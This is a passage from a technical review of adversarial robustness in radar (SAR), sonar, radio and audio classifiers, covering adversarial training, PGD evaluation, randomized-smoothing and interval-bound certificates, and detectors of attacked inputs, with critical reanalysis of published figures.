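Under PGD, the networks keep between 78% and 88% of their clean accuracy on both data sets. Their accuracy on ships is much lower because they classify ships badly even without an attack. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the data, including a severe imbalance between the five classes. They also had only 500 training images of ships, against 2,747 for MSTAR. They do not give the accuracy of the same networks without adversarial training, so the table does not show how much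 of the poor clean accuracy is due to adversarial training.

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* (2021) suggests that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy much more when labelled data are scarce. With all the MSTAR labels, it lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 97.7% to 86.2% and raised its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 2.0% to 79.1%. With a tenth of the labels, it lowered clean accuracy from 77.2% to 42.8%.

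The same study tests a method that begins training without labels to reduce this drawback. For each image, the method finds a perturbation that changes the network's internal representation as much as possible, then trains the network to represent the original and perturbed images similarly. The network learns the classes afterwards. This gave 95.1% accuracy on clean images and 80.9% under PGD, so nearly all the gain over ordinary adversarial training was in clean accuracy. Combined with a faster form of adversarial training, the method reached 97.0% on clean images and 95.4% under attack, and still reached 92.2% with perturbations of up to 16/255.

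Those last figures would be by far the best on MSTAR, but there are reasons to doubt them. DeepFool cut the same network's accuracy to 88.3%. If DeepFool kept to the same budget, PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 7% of the images. The results on FUSAR-Ship are even odder. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 60.47% both without an attack and under each of nine attacks, and the combined method classified one more image correctly under attack at 16/255 than on clean data. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. One image is a small difference in a test set of only 86, but the pattern suggests that the attacks failed for reasons other than the network's robustness.

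### What a PGD test leaves out

Wickramasinghe and colleagues correctly call their 20-step test stronger than the 10-step attack used in training, but it is the same attack run for longer. Both start from the unaltered image and use the same budget and step size. Twenty steps of 2/255 could cover five times the budget, so the attack has more than enough steps to reach the budget's limit. However, the network may have learned to misdirect this particular search, and running the same search for longer is a weak test for that.

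*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) shows that the ranking of defences can change when they are tested with other attacks. The study uses hyperspectral remote-sensing images, which record many narrow bands of colour, to compare standard adversarial training with a variant designed for remote sensing. The variant improved clean accuracy in some cases, but it was consistently less robust than the standard method under a 50-step PGD attack, C&W and AutoAttack (a standard suite of attacks). Some classes gained a great deal from adversarial training, while others remained unusually vulnerable. The radar results above are averages over classes and could hide the same problem.

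The perturbation budget matters as much as the search. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned five normally trained networks with a budget of only 1/255. The defended networks kept their clean accuracy on MSTAR and scored between 70% and 90% under l-infinity attacks. On a set of ship images, the clean accuracy of the ResNets rose, perhaps because the perturbed images acted as extra training data. But when PGD's budget increased to 3/255, the protection on MSTAR almost completely disappeared. On an image scaled to its brightest pixel, 3/255 corresponds to an echo about 39 decibels below the peak, so a very faint change could defeat this defence.

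Adversarial training also protected less well against attacks that used a different norm from the training perturbations. The 2025 study tested attacks with an l2 budget of 0.3. The training perturbations could change every value in its two-channel images of 96 by 96 pixels by 1/255, which gives an l2 size of about 0.53. The l2 attacks therefore had a smaller total budget, but they could concentrate it where it did most harm. AConvNet and the VGG networks gained less protection against them, and the ResNets resisted a one-step attack but did badly against iterative ones.

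A PGD test does not cover perturbations that don't fit any small pixel budget, such as scatterers and the image warps of Zhang and colleagues.

### The vehicle, the background and the view

Adversarial training might also help radar recognition by making networks rely on the vehicle instead of the clutter around it. The 2025 study checked for this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's score back to the pixels that contributed to it. In its examples, the ordinary networks relied heavily on background and shadow, while the adversarially trained ones relied more on the vehicle's strong scatterers. This fits the linear analysis, since a bright scatterer is harder to reverse within a small perturbation budget than a faint texture in the grass.

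However, the evidence consists of selected images, and according to the study, its maps do not always look different when a network is fooled. Zhang and colleagues raise the opposite concern, a "negative robustness" in which a network appears robust because it relies on the uniform background and largely ignores the target's scattering. Robust accuracy alone does not show whether a network relies on the target or the background. A better test would be to repeat Shaya's experiment on an adversarially trained network, blanking out the vehicle and measuring how much accuracy remains.

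*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* describes a newer method that tries to make recognition rely on the target. It uses the target's strongest scattering points to guide a network that reconstructs the target from the attacked image and filters out information unrelated to its class. The reasoning is that the layout of strong scatterers is more stable under perturbation than the image's visual features, which seems plausible for pixel attacks because they can hardly move a bright point. But an added scatterer is itself a strong scattering point and could mislead the reconstruction, so this defence should be tested against added scatterers before anyone relies on it against physical attacks. Arun, Soni and Raj (2026), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*, reviewed research from 2016 to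 2025 and likewise concluded that progress depends partly on defences that take the physics into account.

Nobody appears to have published robust accuracy for a SAR classifier after a large change in viewing conditions. Peng et al. and Wickramasinghe et al. both used the MSTAR split with a two-degree change in depression angle. MSTAR also has harder splits, with a larger change in angle or different versions of the vehicles, which Peng et al. mention but did not use. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which fell steeply when Shaya tested a network on new scenes.

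### Sonar: noise and attacks

Sonar researchers have mostly used adversarial training to cope with noise, and a classifier that copes with noise may still be easy to attack. *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (2020) concerns a detector that finds shipwrecks, plane wrecks and bodies in sonar images. The main noise in such images, especially in shallow water, comes from many small echoes adding together, as radar speckle does. Its strength follows a Rayleigh distribution, whose spread depends on a single number, the variance.

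During training, a small side network predicts a variance for each candidate object. The program draws random noise with that variance and adds it to the detector's internal features. The detector is trained to give the right class and position both with and without the noise. A component called the noise block also adds speckle at an earlier layer. The program removes the side network after training, so it does not slow the detector in use.

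The study measures performance by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. With the same training schedule throughout, the standard detector scored 81.7%. Adding the side network raised this to 88.3%, and adding the noise block as well raised it to 90.6%, for the total gain of 8.9 points that the paper reports. Under the heaviest speckle tested, the standard detector scored 29.2%, the detector with the side network 48.8%, and the detector with both components 87.3%. The test set is small, since its 1,200 images are random crops of only 48 originals.

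The 8.9-point gain comes from test images with no added noise, so it does not measure robustness, although Aubard and colleagues describe it that way. The result under heavy speckle does show a gain in robustness, but only to natural noise. The side network chooses the strength of the noise, which is otherwise random. The method never searches for the most harmful noise, so it does not perform the inner maximisation of adversarial training, despite its name.

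The gap between the two kinds of robustness can be very large. For the 600 by 600 images in this study, the linear model described earlier gives a factor of 600. Random noise never fooled AConvNet in one of the studies described earlier, but in the 2021 SAR study PGD at 8/255 cut the same design's accuracy from 99.8% to 0.1%. A detector that scores 87.3% in heavy speckle has passed a useful test for work at sea, but that score doesn't indicate how it would perform against PGD.

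In *ROSAR* (2024), Aubard and colleagues used PGD attacks to further train a detector that finds harbour walls in side-scan sonar images. They ran the attacks under two limits. One let every pixel change by a set fraction of its own value. The other let selected lines of the image grow darker, as happens naturally when waves lift the sonar out of the water. They generated the perturbed images in advance from the original detector, so unlike standard adversarial training, their method did not keep searching for new weaknesses as the weights changed.

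To measure the effect, they searched for the smallest change with which PGD could make the detector lose or mislabel an object, and counted PGD as having failed if it found nothing within two minutes. Under the pixel limit, the median smallest change rose from 0.73% to 1.37% of each pixel's value. That is nearly double, but if the pixels record amplitude, 1.37% is only about 0.1 decibels. Under the dark-line limit, the median rose from 4.6% dimming to 6.4%. The difference matches the paper's reported improvement of "up to 1.85%", so that figure refers to the extra dimming the detector can tolerate, not to a gain in accuracy.

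Retraining on adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns pasted over the object, gave mixed results against PGD. Under the pixel limit, the median tolerance rose to 1.00%, but the mean fell from 1.07% to 0.98%. This is a weak test of patch training because Aubard and colleagues had only 151 patched images and had computed the patches for a different detector. Still, the result fits the radar finding that training on one kind of perturbation may give little protection against another.

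The retrained detectors also missed more walls. On clean images, the share of walls found fell from 82% to 54% after training under the pixel limit and 53% under the dark-line limit. On images from stormy conditions, it fell from 74% to 53% and 56%, respectively. False alarms fell even more sharply, from 76 to 15 and 24 on the clean images, and average precision stayed about the same or rose slightly. Aubard and colleagues take this as a sign of more reliable detection.

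It could also mean that the retrained detectors report only the clearest walls. That would complicate the robustness result, because the researchers measured tolerance on whatever each detector found. If retraining makes a detector drop its doubtful detections, the remaining ones are probably the hardest to fool, and the median tolerance rises even if no single wall has become harder to hide. Comparing the detectors on walls they all find would show how much of the gain is real.

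## Certified robustness

A classifier that withstands PGD may still fail against a better attack. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size, whatever attack produces it, changes the classifier's answer. Researchers can now certify large networks, but usually only against perturbations far smaller than the echo of a single simulated scatterer.

### What a certificate guarantees

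A certificate for an input x gives a radius R such that

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R.

For a linear classifier with two classes, R is the distance to the decision boundary given earlier, |s(x)| / ‖w‖. For neural networks, the exact distance is much harder to compute. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to be certifiable, cites a proof that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. All known exact methods can therefore take exponentially longer as the network grows. Practical methods instead compute a radius that may be smaller than the true distance to the boundary.

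A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's label stays the same within the certified radius, so a wrong label can also be certified. A program that labels every image "tank", for example, has an infinite radius on every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least r. For the same set of perturbations, certified accuracy can't exceed true robust accuracy, which can't exceed accuracy under PGD. Reporting certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD gives a range that contains the true robust accuracy.

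The software that implements the proof must also be correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certification programs sometimes certified inputs wrongly and that an attacker could exploit this. Some of these programs relied on approximations that do not guarantee a valid bound. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and had a computer check the proof that it is correct.

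### From votes to a radius

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To label an input, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies the result with f, repeats this many times, and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the first tight robustness guarantee for this method. The guarantee does not depend on the design of f, so the method works for networks of any size.

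*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify a larger, fresh batch and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that f gives a noisy copy this class.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

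The second batch has to be fresh because the leading class in the first may have led by chance. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96.

To derive the radius, suppose an attacker shifts the input x by δ, so that the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x. The defender knows only that f gives the leading class to at least a share p of the copies around x, so the proof must allow for the worst network consistent with that. Such a network gives the leading class to the points that the shift makes relatively rarer, and other classes to the points it makes more common. With Gaussian noise, the ratio of the new probability density to the old depends only on how far a point lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst network therefore has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ.

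Before the shift, the distance of a noisy copy from x in this direction has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the leading class wins a share p, the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p). The shift raises the mean to ‖δ‖, and the share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

The leading class keeps its majority while this is above 1/2, which requires the expression in the outer brackets to be positive. Rearranging gives

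‖δ‖ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

A network with a flat boundary reaches this limit, so the guarantee is tight. To certify a larger radius with the same noise and the same p, a defender would need to know more about the network.

In operation, the defender has only the received image, which an attacker may already have altered. The guarantee still helps because if the received image has certified radius R and the original lies within R of it, g gives both the same label.

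Suppose all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label. If the true probability of that label is p, the chance of a unanimous vote is p¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.001, for 99.9% confidence, gives p = 0.9931. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, so R is about 2.46σ, or 0.025 when σ is 0.01.

Using more votes increases the certified radius only a little. A unanimous vote gives a radius of 3.20σ with 10,000 noisy copies and 4.35σ with a million. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed as the method's main weakness. A defender who wants a much larger radius has to add stronger noise, and the classifier must still recognise targets through it.

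### One scatterer against the radius

In 2022, Peng and colleagues measured how much their simulated scatterers changed 88 by 88 images with pixel values from 0 to 1. One scatterer changed an image by a mean l2 distance of 2.87, and three together changed it by a mean of 3.58. The radius in the worked example is 0.025, so the average change from one scatterer is more than a hundred times too large for the certificate to cover.

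To certify a radius of 2.87 with 1,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 1.17, so the noise's standard deviation would exceed the maximum pixel value of 1. Certifying against an ordinary pixel attack is almost as hard, because PGD at 8/255 can change all 7,744 pixels, for an l2 size of up to 2.76. If every pixel may change, a radius of 0.025 guarantees protection only against changes of up to 0.07 of a grey level per pixel.

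The radius is small even compared with the noise used to certify it. With σ = 0.01, the noise in an 88 by 88 image has a typical l2 size of 88 × 0.01 = 0.88, about 36 times the radius. As in the linear classifier described earlier, random changes mostly cancel while deliberately chosen ones add up, so a classifier must tolerate a lot of noise to be certified against a small deliberate change.

The certificate does not cover attacks larger than the radius, though the vote may still be correct. But there is little sign that noise at this level disrupts scatterers. When Peng and colleagues added white noise with σ = 0.01 to images containing one scatterer, the average fooling rate stayed at 53.7%. They classified one noisy version of each image instead of taking a vote, but a majority vote over similar answers would presumably be wrong about as often.

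A certified radius can be compared with the l2 size of a perturbation only if both use the same pixel scale and image size. On a scale from 0 to 255, the radius of 0.025 becomes 6.3, and comparing that with 2.87 would make the certificate wrongly appear to cover the scatterer. On 224 by 224 images, one scatterer has a mean l2 size of 6.98 instead of 2.87, because the enlarged spot covers more pixels.

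### Voting on MSTAR images

In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues compared ordinary smoothing with a vote over artificial views of the target. They describe a test set of 500 MSTAR images, 50 for each of the ten vehicle types. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The noise columns use 100 noisy copies per image, and the scatterer rows use the on-target attack by Ye and colleagues.

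| Attack | No defence | Noise, σ = 0.002 | Noise, σ = 0.01 | Ten views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 99.45 | 28.91 | 94.72 |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 44.04 | 59.63 | 24.06 | 95.45 |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.91 | 94.18 |
| One scatterer | 59.19 | 62.91 | 14.18 | 90.90 |
| Three scatterers | 30.51 | 27.64 | 7.09 | 85.63 |

The percentages do not fit a total of 500 images. No whole number out of 500 gives 99.45%, for example, but 547 out of 550 does. The undefended scores under attack fit 495 images, which is 90% of 550, so they probably exclude the images the classifier got wrong before any attack. The undefended score with one scatterer would be 53.3% over all 550 images, instead of 59.19%.

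Ordinary smoothing does badly here, but the test probably understates how well it can work. Brignac and colleagues describe the classifier only as "pretrained" and do not mention training it on noisy images, which is the usual preparation for smoothing. A network trained without noise may misclassify noisy copies even without an attack. At σ = 0.02, accuracy was 20.00% without an attack and 20.55% under the stronger PGD attack. The attack made little difference because the classifier already misclassified most of the noisy images.

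Even so, the collapse at σ = 0.01 is surprising. Peng and colleagues' networks also had no special training for noise, yet when noise with the same nominal σ was added to images perturbed by the C&W attack, they still recognised about 81% of the vehicles. The newer study's classifier may be unusually brittle, or its pixels may be on a different scale. The paper does not state the pixel scale, so its σ cannot safely be compared with the scatterer size of 2.87.

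The failures under PGD are also consistent with the theory. Brignac and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no certified radii. With 100 unanimous votes at 99.9% confidence, the largest possible certified radius is 1.50σ, or 0.003 when σ is 0.002. On a full 128 by 128 image, PGD with ε = 0.001 can produce a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.128, more than 40 times that radius.

To produce the artificial views, a generative model takes the received image and its viewing angles, builds an internal three-dimensional representation of the scene, and generates a radar image from a new azimuth and elevation. The defence chooses the new angles at random from those in the training data, classifies each generated view, and takes a majority vote. Accuracy on clean images was 85.09% with one view, 92.36% with five and 94.72% with ten. Extra noisy copies brought no such gain. Under PGD at ε =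 0.001, with σ at 0.002, accuracy was 45.09% with one, five or ten copies.

These are the best results against scatterers of any defence study described so far, but they are not certified. The derivation of R relies on the fact that a change of δ to the input moves every noisy copy by exactly δ. A generative model has no such fixed relation between input and output, and a small change to its input could alter all ten views in the same way. If it misidentifies a truck as a tank, it may generate ten views of a tank, and all ten votes will be wrong. A certificate would need a proven limit on how much the generated views can change when the input changes.

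The attacks were not adaptive either, because Brignac and colleagues computed them against the classifier alone and then passed the images through the generator. They leave a white-box attack on the whole defence and a study of how perturbations pass through the generator to future work. The accuracy of about 94% is therefore evidence that the generator removes perturbations designed against the classifier alone, much as a blur removed most PGD perturbations in the earlier filter tests.

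### Radio, Wi-Fi and audio

Research on related signals better shows what smoothing can do when the classifier has trained with noise. In *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied smoothing to networks that identify a radio signal's modulation, the way it carries data, using 220,000 short recordings of 11 modulation types. The energy of the clean signals lay mostly at low frequencies, while that of FGSM and PGD perturbations spread widely, so they added a low-pass filter.

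If the filter comes after the noise, it becomes part of the classifier being smoothed, and the radius formula does not change. If it comes before the noise, the certified radius R applies to the filtered signal, and the radius for the original signal is R/L, where L is the filter's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Halving the filter's output would halve L and double R/L, but it would also make the signal half as strong when the noise is added and therefore harder to classify, so a useful filter has to remove more noise than signal.

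Combining the filter with noise raised average accuracy by 19.37% under FGSM and 18.21% under PGD. When the filter was applied after the noise, certified accuracy was also higher than for adversarially trained classifiers. But the filter's advantage depended on the modulation type. For ten types, it weakened the perturbation by an average of about 1.3 dB more than the signal, but for the eleventh, single-sideband AM, it weakened the signal by 9.79 dB and the perturbation by only 2.99 dB.

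The certified radius is hard to establish because the paper calls its chosen σ of 0.001 a "variance", although σ usually denotes the standard deviation. With 10,000 votes, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.0032 if 0.001 is the standard deviation, or about 0.10 if it is the variance. The paper's example radii of 0.01 and 0.02 fit only the larger limit.

This approach suits perturbations that occupy different frequencies from the signal. A low-pass filter blurs a SAR image, and a scatterer's echo has much the same shape as the vehicle's own bright points, which may be why scatterers survived blurring better than PGD perturbations did in the earlier filter tests.

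Wi-Fi sensing is closer to radar, since it recognises people and their movements from how they alter radio waves. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) trained five kinds of network with noise and tested them on four data sets. For activity recognition on one laboratory set, the smoothed networks averaged 93.7% clean accuracy, 82.1% certified accuracy and 28.6% accuracy under a strong version of PGD. On recordings from real homes and offices, the figures were 77.8%, 39.1% and 22.5%.

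Certified accuracy could not exceed accuracy under attack if both figures covered the same perturbations. The attack's l2 norm could be up to about 32% of the signal's, or about 92 for the laboratory inputs, which contain 85,500 values normalised to a standard deviation of 1. The mean certified radius was 0.59. If the radius uses the same units, which is unclear, the attack limit was more than 150 times the mean certified radius. A reader who saw only the 82.1% figure could badly overestimate the protection.

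The study reports much better results for identifying people, with 97.8% and 99.8% accuracy under attack. However, those attacks were targeted, so they succeeded only if they produced a chosen wrong identity. Both scores were higher than clean accuracy, so they presumably include some wrong answers counted as successful defences. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is inherently easier to defend, but the easier test could explain much of the difference.

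For passive sonar, the most relevant evidence comes from ordinary audio. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) smoothed classifiers of spoken keywords and environmental sounds. They point out that a certificate covers only changes made at the stage where the noise is added. Adding noise to the waveform gives a guarantee against changes to the sound itself, while adding it to the mel spectrogram gives a guarantee against changes to spectrogram values, which cannot be converted directly into a limit on changes to the waveform.

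With σ = 0.02, smoothing the logarithmic mel spectrogram certified 68.42% of the environmental sounds at some radius above zero, compared with 65.53% for smoothing the waveform. The percentages are not directly comparable, because one guarantee covers changes to the spectrogram and the other changes to the waveform. An attacker in the water adds sound to the waveform, so the waveform certificate is the relevant one for a ship classifier.

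The certificate is also very weak. At the same σ, the median certified perturbation was 66 dB below the signal for keywords and 73 dB below it for environmental sounds. An added sound 20 dB below a keyword would be about 200 times larger than the certificate allows. The median radii equal 3.20σ, the maximum possible with 10,000 votes, so these classifiers could probably have tolerated stronger noise and been certified for larger radii.

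Processing the signal after adding noise can also change what the certificate means. When Park and colleagues clipped waveform values beyond ±1, the share of keywords certified at σ = 0.0025 fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. Clipping changed the waveform about 270 times as much as the noise did. The certificate was still valid, but it applied to the classifier with clipping included.

Scaling SAR images raises the same issue. If the noise is added after scaling, the certified radius has to cover both the echo of a bright added object and the dimming it causes in the rest of the image.

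### Interval bounds

Interval-bound certification needs no votes. It starts from the range in which each pixel can lie, x − ε to x + ε, and works out the range of every value in the network, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a linear layer have centres c and half-widths r, the outputs have

centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r,

where W holds the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values, and b the constants it adds. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no l-infinity perturbation of size ε can change the answer.

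The ranges are valid but often much too wide, because the method does not track how values depend on one another. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width accumulates from layer to layer, and an ordinary network's score ranges soon overlap so much that the method cannot prove that the predicted class will stay the same.

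Researchers therefore train networks to keep these ranges narrow. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combine interval training with guidance from an adversarially trained network of the same design, then certify the result with a slower, more exact verifier. The table gives percentage accuracy on one set of handwritten digits and two sets of small photographs. AutoAttack is the standard suite of attacks mentioned earlier.

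| Data set | Budget ε | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

The attack and certified figures are close, so the true robust accuracy is known to within about three points. However, the certified network loses a lot of ordinary accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network that provided the guidance scored 73.55% on clean images and 41.99% under AutoAttack, both higher than the certified network. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but this remains unproven because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for it within 1,000 seconds each.

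Some bounds are tighter than intervals, but training on them gives worse results, which other researchers attribute to a less smooth training objective. SortNet, a different design, did better at 8/255, where it certified 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images, but it did worse than the network by Melis and colleagues on the other three tests. Its structure prevents any score from changing by more than the largest pixel change, so if the top score leads the next by more than 2ε, no perturbation of size ε can reverse their order.

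MSTAR might be easier to certify than these photographs, because it has few classes and its test images closely resemble its training images. A certificate at the 8/255 limit would still not cover scatterers, because a scatterer changes its brightest pixels by roughly 0.4, more than ten times that limit. The only limit in the table close to 0.4 is for digits, which are nearly pure black and white and so remain recognisable after large changes in grey level.

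### Certifying scatterers instead of pixels

A more useful certificate for radar would guarantee that no set of up to k scatterers, each below a stated strength and within a stated area, can change the label. Researchers have certified photograph classifiers against families of transformations chosen in advance. No one appears to have published a certificate over physical parameters for SAR images or sonar.

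Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) move towards more realistic perturbations in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. For each image, their method finds 500 similar images and adds noise only in the directions in which those images differ. In a test of whether faces were smiling, it certified 92% of 100 images at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. However, the same σ produces different amounts of noise in the two methods, because ordinary smoothing uses it to set the noise in every pixel, while this method uses it to multiply natural variation that is close to zero in most directions.

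By design, this certificate does not cover arbitrary changes to an image. It probably does not cover an added scatterer either, since the training images contain no such objects. It also assumes that the noise pattern stays fixed while the image changes. A defender who receives an altered image would use that image to find its neighbours and could get a different pattern, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to an attack.

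For radar, a defence could add the noise earlier, to the complex samples that record both strength and phase. Forming the image, taking magnitudes and scaling would then become part of the classifier that votes, as a filter placed after the noise does. Echoes add linearly in these samples, so adding k scatterers, each with an echo of l2 size at most a, changes the data by at most k × a. A certified radius R would therefore cover them at any positions and phases if k × a were no larger than R. This would solve the problem of phase, but a scatterer as bright as the vehicle's strongest point would still need a very large radius.

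The noise could instead take the form of random scatterers at fixed positions on and around the vehicle. If an attacker places a scatterer at one of these positions, its strength adds to the random strength there. The derivation of R then works with strengths in place of pixels, and the classifier's input contains much less noise because the rest of the scene stays clean. Scatterers placed between the fixed positions are harder to handle because the phase of an echo is very sensitive to position. The proof would need closely spaced positions or an allowance for scatterers between them.

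A certificate against an attacker who can use a limited number of scatterers of any strength would need a different kind of vote. The defender could classify many copies of the image, each showing only a small part of it, and choose the class with the most votes. If each scatterer can affect at most q votes, k scatterers can reduce the winner's lead by at most 2kq, so a larger lead guarantees that they cannot change the result. But the sidelobes of a very bright echo reach across the image, and scaling to the brightest pixel changes the whole image. The processor would have to suppress the sidelobes and use a fixed scale for the limit of q votes to hold.

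Interval bounds could in principle start from ranges of scatterer position and strength instead of ranges of pixel values, but they would work only over tiny ranges of position, again because of phase. At a wavelength of 3.1 cm, moving a scatterer 2 mm along the line of sight turns the phase of its echo by about 46 degrees. Dividing a seven-metre vehicle into 2 mm steps gives 3,500 positions, or about 43 billion combinations for three scatterers, not counting their cross-range positions or strengths.

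Each of these proofs would also depend on the radar model. If the model's image can differ from the real one by an l2 distance of e, the certificate must leave a margin of at least e. Nobody has measured that error for a reflector beside a vehicle. Without an absolute scale for MSTAR images, even a valid limit on scatterer strength would not correspond to a known size of real reflector.

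## Detecting suspicious inputs

Adversarial training and smoothing are meant to keep the classifier's label correct under attack. A detector separately determines whether to use that label. It computes a suspicion score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold τ. If the score is at or below τ, the system reports the label. If the score is higher, the system withholds the label and either rejects the input or passes it to a person.

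Gao and colleagues note that a detector leaves the classifier unchanged but cannot recognise targets itself. When it correctly flags an altered image of a tank, someone still has to identify the target.

The detection rate is the share of tampered inputs that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold τ raises both. Researchers often summarise the trade-off by the AUROC, the probability that a random tampered input scores higher than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

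### Disagreement among sampled networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed set. To classify an image, the program draws T sets of weights from this distribution, obtains predictions p₁, …, p_T, one from each set, and averages them. Training makes the predictions tend to agree on images like those in the training set. They can differ more on unfamiliar images, so disagreement may reveal adversarial images if those also differ enough from the training images.

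Mutual information measures the disagreement. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

I = H( (1/T) Σₜ pₜ ) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c.

Suppose there are two classes and two sampled networks, which predict (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.20 nats, so the mutual information is about 0.49 nats. If both networks predict (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same, but each prediction also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is zero. The score therefore separates images on which the networks' predictions conflict from images on which every network's prediction is uncertain.

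The score is also zero when both networks predict (0.05, 0.95) and both are wrong, so an attack that fools every sampled network in the same way does not raise it.

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, tested this method on MSTAR with their 2023 on-target attack. They used three networks and one, two or three simulated scatterers, with 500 genuine and 500 attacked images in each test. The detector caught 66% to 86% of the attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 81% to 92% at a rate of 20%. The AUROC was near 0.9 throughout.

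These results are useful because the attack is one of the more physically plausible. But the detection rates appear to count every attacked image, including those the classifier still labels correctly. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a study of detectors for photographs, uses a better measure, which counts an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier and gets past the detector. For example, one scatterer fooled AConvNet on 52% of images. If a detector missed 20% of the attacked images, the share that fooled the classifier and got past the detector could be from zero to 20%, depending on which images the detector missed.

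Ye and colleagues do not report testing their method against an attack that tries to lower the mutual information as well as change the label. This matters because the results of the 2018 study that inspired their method depended on coding errors. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that the 2018 code, among other errors, cropped the noisy comparison images wrongly and twice applied the function that turns scores into probabilities. After they corrected the code, detection was no better than random.

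They then ran their own tests on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They rejected the images with the most uncertain predictions first and averaged the accuracy on the remainder over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. By this measure a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejects every clean image first 12.5%. On small photographs, three kinds of Bayesian network scored between 77% and 85% under the one-step FGSM attack, but only between 20% and 23% under PGD. PGD had made predictions on the attacked images more certain than those on the clean ones, although it was designed only to change the predicted label. The best result under their strongest attack was 60%, on handwritten digits, with a sampling method that is practical only for small networks.

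A scatterer attack has far fewer values to adjust than PGD, so it may be less able to make all the sampled networks give the same wrong answer. Testing this would require running a scatterer search against the classifier and the detector together.

### A label that changes after filtering

A simpler check classifies each input before and after filtering and flags it if the label changes. In the earlier filter tests on MSTAR, a Gaussian filter undid nearly every C&W attack and rarely changed a correct label, so this check would catch almost all of those attacks with few false alarms.

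The check does much worse against added scatterers. With one added scatterer, the same filter lowered the fooling rate only from 53.7% to 43.0%. At least a fifth of the successful attacks would trigger an alarm, because the filter restored the correct label. The rest would trigger one only if the filter changed one wrong label to another.

A trained network can replace the filter. In *T-ADD*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one to recover clean signals from perturbed ones for systems that estimate the direction of a radio source. Their method passes on the cleaned signal without flagging the input as suspicious, but a detector could compare the direction estimates from before and after cleaning.

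Wang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique for SAR Image Classification*, first take the Fourier transform of an image and divide the standard deviation of the spectrum's values by their mean, because the pixel attacks they tried shift this ratio. They then run images that pass this test through an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and flag any image on which the two disagree. On an equal mix of genuine and attacked MSTAR images, the method's detection accuracy was between 95.7% and 97.8%, compared with between 80% and 87% for a lightweight Bayesian detector.

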